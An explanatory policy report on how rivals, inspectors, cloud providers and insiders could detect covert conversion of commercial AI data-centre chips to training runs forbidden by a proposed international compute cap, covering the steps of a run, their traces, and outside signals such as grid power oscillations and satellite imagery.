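# Warning signs that commercial AI computing capacity is being converted to a covert training run

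## What a conversion is and who could notice it

A conversion is the covert switch of AI chips in a known civilian data centre from work that an agreement permits to a training run that it forbids. Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with AI limits have proposed that governments cap the training of new, more capable models while companies keep running the models they already have. Under such a cap, data centres would stay open and busy with customers, and the company or state that runs one (the operator) could turn part of it to forbidden work without building anything. An observer (a rival state, an inspectorate, a cloud provider or the public) would have to infer the change from its side effects, such as the power a site draws or the capacity that customers can no longer buy. No government has signed such a cap, so there has not yet been a real conversion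 to detect.

### Training, serving and the chips that do both

An AI model of the current type is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training is computing that changes the weights. The chips run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the desired one, work backwards to find which way each weight should move, and adjust it. They repeat this an enormous number of times. One chip would take far too long, so thousands share the work and exchange their corrections. Serving, which engineers call inference, runs a customer's request forwards through the model to produce an answer, without changing the weights.

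The same chip can do both training and serving because nearly all the work in each is multiplying large tables of numbers, with the weights held in fast memory beside the processor. Serving has no backward pass and needs far less traffic between groups of chips. Those differences matter a good deal for detection, but they don't stop an operator from loading other software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists chips that can only serve among the safeguards whose development would have to start early. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI.

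In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the weights then shift towards whatever scored well. This is training because the weights change, but a large part of the run consists of the model writing answers, which looks much like serving on the chips. An observer who looks only for the classic training pattern could therefore miss much of the run.

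### What a limit would forbid and allow

The most fully worked-out example also comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. States would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers had already passed the upper limit by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using models like these but could not change them much, because the draft limits further training of any model that predates the agreement to 10²³ operations.

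The MIRI researchers count operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas operations can be calculated from the number of chips and the hours they run. They measure chips in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100. They would require any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, or roughly $500,000 worth in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. On their assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

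Under the same assumptions, an operator with 10,000 H100-equivalents at a commercial site would pass the 10²⁴ line in about 28 hours, and the 10²³ line for modifying an existing model in under three hours. An observer would therefore have almost no time to catch the violation as it happens. But an operator who already serves models trained with more compute would gain little from a run that stopped just over the line. To build something better than the models on the market, a cheating operator would have to train for much longer, and the warning signs have to reveal that longer run.

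How much longer depends on how fast training methods improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen threefold each year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that the rate may now be tenfold or more. After three years at the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run 27 times larger using today's methods. At the tenfold rate, it would match one a thousand times larger. For this reason, the MIRI draft would ban much of the research behind such gains. The ban is probably the draft's most contentious provision, and it is harder to police than the number of chips.

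In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose no single cap. They consider a range of rules on data-centre computation that could cover the development of models, their deployment, or both. They concluded in mid-2025 that states could not verify compliance with an agreement that took effect at once, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to train a model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, small sites matter as well as large ones.

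The decision to let serving continue rests on the judgement that the models already in service are safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could do catastrophic harm merely by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would need controls on serving too, and that these would be more invasive. Keeping the commercial benefits of the chips also means accepting that they could be converted. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the chips in place shortens the time a state would need to break out of the agreement. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild.

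### Three ways to cheat

A state that wanted to evade such a cap could build a secret data centre, but larger sites are easier to find. The MIRI team thinks that intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because many small sites may one day be able to work as one.

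Diversion is the theft of chips from the legitimate stock to supply a secret site. The chips might disappear on the way from the factory or be smuggled out of a declared data centre. The traditional remedy is for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The MIRI draft adds a register that each state would update every 90 days and a requirement of two weeks' notice before any chip is moved.

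None of this applies to a conversion, in which the buildings, chips and power supply are already on the record and only their use changes. An inspector who counts the chips finds the right number. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates the task of proving that no actor has a hidden data centre from the task of accounting for everything that the known data centres do. A state that succeeds at the first task could still fail at the second.

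Conversion also appeals to a cheater because there is nothing to build or smuggle. IFP reports that leading AI companies now spend more of their computing on developing new models than on serving customers, so a cap would leave them with many chips that had recently been used for training, along with the software and engineers that ran them. IFP's version of "pacing", the current term for managing the speed of AI development, would encourage companies to move chips and talent from the riskiest research into serving and new applications, and a conversion would reverse that move.

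However, the cheat has to work at a site that observers already watch, with chips that someone was already using. Spreading the run over several sites would make the change at each one smaller; Scher and Thiergart give the example of clusters of about 5,000 chips working together. The cheat also doesn't need to own the site. According to IFP, the White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that it reached through cloud services in Thailand. No training cap applied to that run, but if there were a cap, the site's owner could be an unwitting party to a violation, or even the first to notice it.

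### Who could notice

What an observer can learn depends mostly on how close the operator lets them come.

Outside observers can look for a conversion without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph a site and its cooling plant, grid data may show its power consumption, and cloud prices may move when capacity leaves the market. Intelligence services can also use intercepted messages and informants. Harack and colleagues call this unilateral verification and rate it useful for tracking the broad shape of a country's activity, such as its investment in chips and power stations. They think it is of limited use for verifying rules about computation, because one state cannot reliably learn what another state's machines are calculating. That is discouraging for detecting a conversion, which leaves the broad shape unchanged. Even so, IFP expects that if governments reached an agreement before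 better tools were ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to play a large role in certifying compliance.

A cooperative observer works with access that the operator has granted, usually because an agreement requires it. The tools include power meters inside the building, devices that tap the network between chips, on-site inspectors and telemetry (a chip's reports of its own power, temperature and memory use). These give a much closer view of the computation, but they depend on equipment that the suspected party holds. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade both the on-chip and the off-chip methods until research has made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably tell training from serving by power consumption alone if a well-resourced state were trying to hide the difference. They think it could become feasible if inspectors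 had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the site itself.

People inside the company may also know about a conversion directly. They include engineers, managers, technicians and, in a few companies, embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working among the staff. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soon, but that their value is uncertain because it depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. A state that can confine a conversion to a few dozen trusted engineers has much less to fear from whistleblowers than one that needs hundreds.

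These categories overlap. Baker and colleagues group national intelligence work with the methods that rely on personnel, and a recruited engineer does give a foreign agency an inside view. A cloud provider has the same meters and network logs for its own building that a cooperative observer would have, without any treaty, though it may know little about what a customer runs on the rented chips. Still, what observers can detect depends more on their access than on their instruments. For example, someone reading a satellite image could explain a drop in a site's power draw in many ways, while someone who can see which chips went idle could rule some of them out.

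### Where matters stood in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people in the industry were arguing openly about whether to slow AI development. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures on 2 August, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

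Fortune (2026) noted that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", only the option of one. IFP called the term "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. Pachocki went further in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

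Governments had done much less. After a summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but that agreement doesn't address training (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

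Researchers from the two countries were further along than their leaders. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, describes ways the two states might check each other's commitments, but cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Few people could do that testing. Even by an optimistic measure, IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on the technical side of the field. IFP judges that governments wanting a reliable agreement immediately would probably have to fall back on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

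## The steps of a conversion and the traces each step leaves

Investigators looking for a hidden data centre can check for signs of construction and purchasing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for AI agreements and sorts their methods for finding such sites into physical detection, such as satellite images and power monitoring, and human sources, such as whistleblowers and interviews. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Baker and colleagues also point to the records of firms that supply data-centre components. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil,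 Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that customs officers could watch for chip imports beyond what a region's declared sites need.

A converted site passes all of these tests unless an insider reveals the conversion. It has cooling towers because it serves customers, its chips have a known owner, and nobody imports anything. Extra cabling between racks, or new chips to replace the ones taken from customers, could still be a sign, but a growing cloud company installs both all year. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the misuse of a known site as a separate problem, and the eight proposals cover it more fully. They think it is the easier problem, because inspectors can watch each chip however small the run, and can cut the power if all else fails. That assumes inspectors have standing access to every chip. An observer with less access has to rely on the traces of the conversion itself.

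### Before the main run

Published accounts of ordinary training runs give the order of the steps. The fullest recent one is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At the report's rate of six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly three times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues proposed, so Beam is about the size of run that a cap would forbid. However, Reflection AI had no reason to hide its run, and a developer carefully hiding one would leave fewer traces.

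The decision to convert leaves almost nothing for an outsider to see. A few people learn of it and agree on who else may know, and someone decides what the official records will show. Those records matter more if companies have to publish how they use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job with its owner, chip type and hours, and publish a breakdown every two weeks or so through a channel where misreporting is punished. They expect chief executives and boards to start checking their own staff to avoid publishing false figures. Under such a rule, a conversion would begin with a false entry that auditors could look for.

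The team can be smaller than the credits of a published model suggest. Reflection AI names more than 200 contributors, but their work covers everything from web data to safety testing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, groups its contributors by role. It lists 13 people for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and 17 for the later stages. Two people are on both lists, which makes 28 in total. Credits leave out the technicians who replace broken parts, so 28 is a minimum. Colleagues would notice the team's members leaving their usual projects.

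The next step is to collect training data. Beam's developers began with 245 billion web pages, some from a public archive and some from commercial suppliers, and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. An operator starting without data would need a similar collection, and its suppliers would know what they had sold.

Developers also rehearse on small models. Beam's team tested every change to its recipe on a "ladder" of models with between 0.3 and 6 billion active weights before training at full size. If those models had the same ratio of tokens to weights as the final run, the largest took about 2 × 10²³ operations. Under the MIRI draft, a run of that size would need approval and monitoring, but a model of up to about 1.3 billion active weights would stay under 10²² operations and need no permission. Beam's team learned little from models below half a billion, so a cheat could usefully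 rehearse only in the narrow range between about 0.5 and 1.3 billion without crossing any limit on run size. The draft's separate ban on research might cover this work, but an observer would have to know its purpose.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a typical calendar for these stages. Companies plan infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training begins, design the model 1 to 3 months before, run scaling experiments in the last 2 to 6 weeks, and commit the chips between a few days and two weeks ahead. The figures are approximate and rest partly on informal conversations with AI company employees. In a conversion, most of the first stage is unnecessary because the site already exists. According to the study, a developer who expands an existing model can skip the design stage and may need fewer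 experiments.

### Taking over the chips

Moving chips from serving customers to training is routine. DeepSeek serves users on all its machines by day and moves some of them to research and training at night, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's own overview. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing chips between AI services, describes an earlier system called Lyra that lends idle serving chips to training jobs and then takes them back. Training jobs suit this arrangement because they save their progress regularly and can wait for minutes, whereas a service with customers online has to be running again within seconds.

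Training at night would therefore not stand out at a company that already works this way. But a large run also needs its chips during the daytime peak, unless the operator lets it take much longer. Beam's pretraining ran over 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, and other work used the cluster for only 1.7 of those days. Customers, or researchers whose jobs had to wait, would notice losing that much capacity.

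The operator also has to group the chips to work as one machine. Beam's developers used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the run, sent the heaviest traffic over the very fast links inside each rack, and joined the racks through a slower network. They used the same racks and network for their core serving capacity, so a conversion at a site like theirs would need no new cable. A site with less bandwidth between racks would need physical work, which an inspector could see.

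To convert a cluster, an operator may only need to change a job's priority in the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which chips. Reflection AI built a scheduler that ranks all jobs in a strict order and pauses or moves the lower ones to make room. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Chinese equipment maker ZTE that handles training and serving together on clusters of up to tens of thousands of chips, and several data centres already run it. At a site with such a scheduler, the change leaves a line in a log and displaces some users, who may ask what happened.

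The next step is a trial launch. Before committing the whole cluster, Beam's developers ran the final software on fewer chips and compared its speed, memory use and error with their estimates. Machines that had been under repair also had to pass a stress test of at least two hours. These tests are the first time the forbidden job runs on the converted chips, and they are short enough to be mistaken for maintenance.

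### The main run and what follows it

During the main run, the traces become physical and continuous. The chips repeatedly compute and exchange corrections. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter on the whole facility can detect this cycle, but tested this only on simulated data and assumed about one cycle a second. Beam's published figures imply a cycle closer to three seconds long.

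Large training runs also break down often. Beam's pretraining recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours, and typically took about an hour to get back to full speed after each one. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Customers come and go gradually, so thousands of chips stopping and restarting together should look odd to anyone with readings from the chips. A training run also writes to storage at regular intervals. Beam saved a 7.7-terabyte copy of its state every 250 steps, or about every 13 minutes of running.

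All this work needs people. Two of Beam's engineers were on call at any time, in 24-hour shifts, with a logbook of every failure. Alerts and some measurements went through outside companies' services, so those companies could have seen that a run was under way. A covert operator would have to do without such services. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) judges that the need for hands-on maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a large run under the sea. Maintenance is hardly an obstacle in a known data centre, because technicians are there every day.

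Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and for Beam it was the bigger job, using about 10,500 chips for around four weeks. About 80% of those chips generated attempts at problems, which resembles serving and ran on an ordinary open-source serving program. Two other traces are more distinctive. The training chips kept sending new weights to the chips that generated the attempts, whereas a commercial service changes its weights only occasionally. Beam's developers also ran the programs the model wrote in isolated test environments, which were spread over more than 20 clusters, two cloud companies and four regions. Unless an operator kept all such environments in-house, an outside cloud company would hold records of them.

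If the operator starts from a model it already has, the forbidden run could consist entirely of reinforcement learning. The sequence would then mostly lack the pretraining data, the series of small models of increasing size, and the classic training pattern.

Testing the model looks like light serving. Outside firms also tested Beam before its release, but a covert operator could hardly invite outside testers. Using the model leaves a trace only if its new abilities show up in products or in the behaviour of the state that has it, and by then the model is finished.

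| Step | Trace | Who could see it | When | If the operator already trains models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and secrecy rules | New access limits; false entries in records of chip use | Insiders, auditors | Before the main run | Unchanged |
| Gathering a team | Transfers, hiring, people missing from other projects | Colleagues, recruiters, foreign agencies | Before | Shrinks to a few reassignments |
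| Preparing data and code | Bulk data purchases; a series of small trial models | Data suppliers, staff, a cloud provider | Before | Mostly vanishes |
| Freeing chips | Less capacity for customers; research jobs left waiting | Customers, displaced users | Just before, then throughout | Shrinks if research chips are spare |
| Regrouping network and scheduler | Changed priorities; new cabling where links are thin | System administrators, inspectors | Just before | Mostly vanishes |
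| Trial launches | Short bursts of training | Holders of power or chip readings | Days before | Resemble permitted small runs |
| Main run | Power cycle, mass restarts, regular large writes to storage | Holders of power, chip or storage readings; shift staff | During | Unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning | Serving without customers; frequent new weights; test environments | Network monitors, outside cloud companies | During, or as the main run itself | Unchanged |
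| Testing and use | Internal test traffic; unexplained new abilities | Insiders, users, rivals | After | Unchanged |

### Operators that already train and operators that only rent

As the last column shows, the companies best able to cheat leave the fewest traces beforehand, which makes early warning difficult. Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical but plausible breakdown of an AI company's computing: 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and 7% sits idle. In their second example, after a slowdown, research falls to 20% and serving rises to 51%. The company could secretly reverse that shift with a decision, a change of priorities and perhaps a week or two of final checks. It would already have the network, team and code it needed, and its permitted small runs would explain why it had kept the engineers and software.

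Careful accounts would help detect covert runs, but only those above a certain size. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error in a company's breakdown to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. In a fleet of 250,000 H100-equivalents, that is 15,000 of them. Beam's pretraining used about 14,000, counting each GB300 as a little over two H100s based on peak speed. A run of Beam's size could therefore fit within the margin of error at a very large company.

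Huge training jobs are normal at such a company today, so seeing one is not evidence of a covert run. Under a cap, no job of that size would be legitimate, so the traces left during the run would be much stronger evidence than they are now, even though there would be fewer traces before it.

A company that only serves other developers' models falls in between. It has the chips and people who know how to keep them running, and may have a fast network, but it lacks training data and engineers who have managed a large run. Software is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Reflection AI, for example, built its own training system on Megatron-LM, which is public code.

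A cloud firm that only rents out chips would take the longest to convert. Its customers hold the chips under contract, so it must end contracts, let them lapse or find spare machines. It must also buy data, hire people who can train models, and work up through trial models. On Erben and colleagues' timeline, design and experiments alone could take one to three months, during which recruiters, suppliers and customers might notice something. A tenant that already trains models elsewhere would skip these steps by bringing finished code and data, and the firm might see nothing unusual until the job started.

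A state could avoid most of the cloud firm's difficulties by lending it a team from a national laboratory, with the data and code ready. Most of the early traces would then be at the laboratory. An observer watching only the data centre would see little more than some new user accounts before the chips were reassigned.

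## Power, heat and cooling seen from outside the site

An observer outside the site cannot see the chips, but the electricity they use has to come in and the heat they produce has to go out. Nearly all the power a chip draws becomes heat, so an observer can learn much the same thing from a substation, a cooling tower or a gas turbine's exhaust, with different delays and errors. Most of this information is about how hard the machines are working. However, large training runs also make power use rise and fall rapidly, which serving mostly does not.

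### Why training power swings

The chips in a large training run work in step, because none can begin the next round until all of them have finished exchanging corrections. Their power use therefore rises and falls together. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can fall close to its idle level while it communicates. In their readings from a large production job, most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Beam's cycle of about three seconds falls inside that range.

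*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, reports that an Nvidia H100's power draw drops by about 80% almost instantly when a communication phase begins. The chips also wait together while the system saves a copy of the model. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) puts a large job's combined power swings at tens of megawatts, repeating every 1 to 20 seconds.

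The swings are this large because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. Suppose each of 10,000 servers varies its draw by one kilowatt. If they all change at once, the site's demand changes by 10 megawatts. If they change independently, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical change in the site's demand is one kilowatt times the square root of 10,000, or 100 kilowatts. Serving is closer to the second case, because requests arrive at scattered times and go to small, independent groups of machines. A serving site's power still rises and falls over 24 hours, because customers tend to be awake at the same time.

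In 2023, Patel and colleagues at Microsoft published POLCA, an early study comparing power use in training and serving clusters. Power could jump within two seconds by up to 37.5% of the supply reserved for the machines in training clusters, compared with 9% in serving clusters. Training peaks also came within about 3% of the limit, while serving left about 21% unused (recounted in Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, 2026). The Microsoft researchers wanted to know how many extra serving machines they could fit under the same power limit. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest because Nvidia has since added a feature to its chips that smooths these swings.

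### What newer measurements add

Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado recorded power ten times a second on servers with four H100s each. When they fine-tuned (trained further) a Meta language model with 70 billion weights on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, the fluctuation in power grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, as it should if their power use rises and falls together. When they trained an image generator on 16 servers, total power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, mainly because the run stopped at intervals to test the model. A single server answering a steady stream of requests levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, four-fifths of its rated maximum. The largest of these jobs used 64 chips, about a hundredth of the number that pretrained Beam, so the experiment alone cannot show that the fluctuation keeps growing in proportion up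 to the scale of a forbidden run. The production readings from Choukse and colleagues suggest that it does.

The team then used its recordings to simulate two whole facilities over a year. One was a 10-megawatt site running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs, timed like those in Shanghai AI Lab's records. The other was a 1-megawatt site serving a language model to users whose requests followed patterns from Microsoft's cloud.

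As expected, demand at the serving site rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. The training site also had a daily cycle, because researchers submit most of their jobs during the working day. Demand there rose after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m. At both sites the cycle faded when average utilisation, the share of servers in use, reached 80%, because most machines were then busy around the clock.

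An outsider could calculate the ratio of a site's peak demand to its average. At 60% utilisation the ratio was 1.52 for the serving site and 1.54 for the training site, and at 80% it was 1.21 and 1.24. These differences are too small to tell the sites apart. Their weekly patterns differed more, with the training site busiest on Thursday and Saturday evenings, but that may be a habit of one laboratory.

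These simulations do not model a conversion. They advance in one-minute steps, too coarse for swings that last seconds, and the training site ran thousands of small jobs a day, whereas a covert run would be one enormous job. A run that held its chips for three weeks would have no daily rhythm, so it would flatten the site's curve. Rising customer demand also flattens the curve. When the utilisation of the simulated serving site rose from 40% to 80%, its peak-to-average ratio fell from 2.04 to 1.21 without any training.

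### What an outsider can record

In 2026 IFP urged US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's cooperation. It compared this to US agencies' tracking of nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agencies would use intercepted communications, informants, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply chain records to learn where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing and how they use it. Physical observation is good at locating computing but much weaker at revealing how it is used, which is the only thing a conversion changes.

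A grid instrument could in principle detect the training cycle if it takes at least two voltage or current readings per cycle, or about six a second to cover the range that Choukse and colleagues measured. They report that large cyclical loads can make lights flicker and excite oscillations in long transmission lines, and that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid disturbance reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle a second.

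Of everything an outsider can record, power oscillations come closest to showing what a site is doing, but they would be hard to base an accusation on because other equipment causes them too. In January 2019, an unstable generating unit at a Florida power plant caused an oscillation with a source of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when the unit went offline. A run of Beam's size would be much harder to detect than that. At the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use, about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would draw around 14 megawatts, or less on newer chips that do more work per watt, and only part of that draw would oscillate.

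There is also little public evidence of how such signals look from outside the site. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* reported in August 2025 that measurements from the newest data centres were not yet public, and it relied on a model of their demand instead. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also had only simulated data for their test of a facility power meter.

Ordinary metering is slower. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and may fine a customer whose demand strays too far from the plan. Five minutes covers about 100 of Beam's cycles, so the swing averages out, but the utility would still see the level of demand and any sudden step. In 2024, grid operators noticed a data-centre load in Virginia fall by 1.5 gigawatts within 82 seconds, after a fault on a transmission line. Covert training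 didn't cause that drop, but a large training run that crashed would produce a smaller one.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider how an investigator could look for hidden data centres by searching utility records for a high, flat load. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories have the same profile. US officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A flat load is normal at a known data centre, so it would not by itself suggest a covert training run. Another state would also need the utility's cooperation to get the records.

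Thermal satellites measure the temperature of roofs and cooling equipment. Landsat-8, a public satellite, passes over a given place every 16 days. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* notes that Landsat-8's thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres and that clouds leave gaps in the record. At that resolution, a 10-megawatt data centre with a footprint of 2,000 square metres would fill a fifth of a pixel. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, takes images day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, so the same building would cover about 160 pixels.

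SatVu, the thermal-imaging company that operates HotSat-2, sells thermal imaging as a way to see whether a site is working. It says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that heat shows when a data centre has started up, often days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible because an idle hall gives off much less heat than a busy one. To demonstrate the method, SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and pointed out the active cooling systems and substations. Bitcoin mines give off heat in the same way as AI sites, although they run no AI. Scher and Thiergart expect infrared images to help confirm that a data centre is in use, but doubt that satellites could distinguish AI sites from other data centres. Distinguishing training from serving within one AI site would be harder still.

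The most detailed outside work so far has used satellite images, mostly to track construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

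The same study looked at the AI company xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Aerial photographs from April 2025 had shown 35 gas turbines there, although the company had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI removed some, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

In both cases outsiders found that a company's statements or permits didn't match what was on the ground, which is the kind of discrepancy an inspectorate would look for. But they found it because somebody had built, or failed to build, something large. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical images are better for monitoring construction than continuing activity, because little changes outside a finished data centre. Cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there.

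Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. According to its *Methodology*, analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. They convert those figures into cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then divide by a factor that allows for heat from other equipment to get the power available to the computers. At a Google site in Omaha, seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in the permit. About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

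That is accurate enough for a census of AI computing, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. But the margin of error is far too wide to catch a conversion. For a site that Epoch AI puts at 170 megawatts, a factor of 1.4 either way means anything from about 120 to 240 megawatts. The estimate covers capacity rather than use, so a hall full of idle chips would get the same number as a busy one. Epoch AI also says that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site, or how much of it they use.

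Some satellite images do show activity. Many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different instant, so a spinning fan blade appears in several places and leaves a coloured smear. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a case study of a campus in Inner Mongolia, uses these smears to judge which buildings are running. Smears were visible at the first building on 11 June 2025. The next sign in Epoch AI's timeline that it was still running is water vapour above its cooling towers on 5 March 2026. The gap of almost nine months is long enough for a dozen consecutive runs the length of Beam's pretraining.

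Turning fans may be weak evidence that a data center is operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* records smears on a few fans of one building at a site in Alabama, which suggest the fans were turning, while the land around a second building was still unfinished. At that point, Epoch AI put the site's working capacity at zero.

Some operators burn gas on or near the site, and outsiders can measure the exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) tracks emissions from the power plant that feeds Colossus 2, a newer Memphis site that draws nearly a gigawatt, using a satellite that scans the United States every hour. Single images were too noisy, so the researchers rotated them to align the wind direction and averaged them over two weeks. The plume first appeared in December 2025, and after February 2026 emissions averaged about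 19 times the level expected from the plant's permit.

Measuring turbine emissions by satellite reveals more about equipment use than counting cooling fans does. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, so Gauld and colleagues infer that the plant was running only part of its equipment at first. But the random error of a two-week estimate is about 213 kilograms an hour, equivalent to the emissions of roughly 230 megawatts of turbines at the rate they found. A 14-megawatt training run would add about 13 kilograms an hour. The method also works only if the turbines pollute heavily. If the plant had met its permit, the satellite would have detected nothing.

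| Observation | Time resolution | What it shows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast voltage or current readings | Fractions of a second | Large synchronised computing, a hint of training | Operators smooth the swings; other equipment also oscillates |
| Utility metering | 5 to 15 minutes | Level of demand, sudden steps, daily rhythm | The training cycle averages out |
| Thermal satellites | Single moments, up to weeks apart | That a site is running, and roughly which parts | Any computing gives off the same heat |
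| Optical satellites | Single moments, sometimes months apart | Construction, cooling capacity, turning fans | Almost nothing about use |
| Satellite readings of turbine exhaust | Hourly images, averaged over two weeks | How hard an unfiltered gas plant is working | Misses clean plants and changes below hundreds of megawatts |

### Smoothed loads

Power swings are the one outside signal that depends on the type of computing, and the industry is trying to remove them. They can strain turbine shafts and transmission lines, so a utility may limit how quickly a customer's demand changes and how much it varies at the frequencies that do damage. An operator running a large, legal training job therefore has good reason to smooth its power demand.

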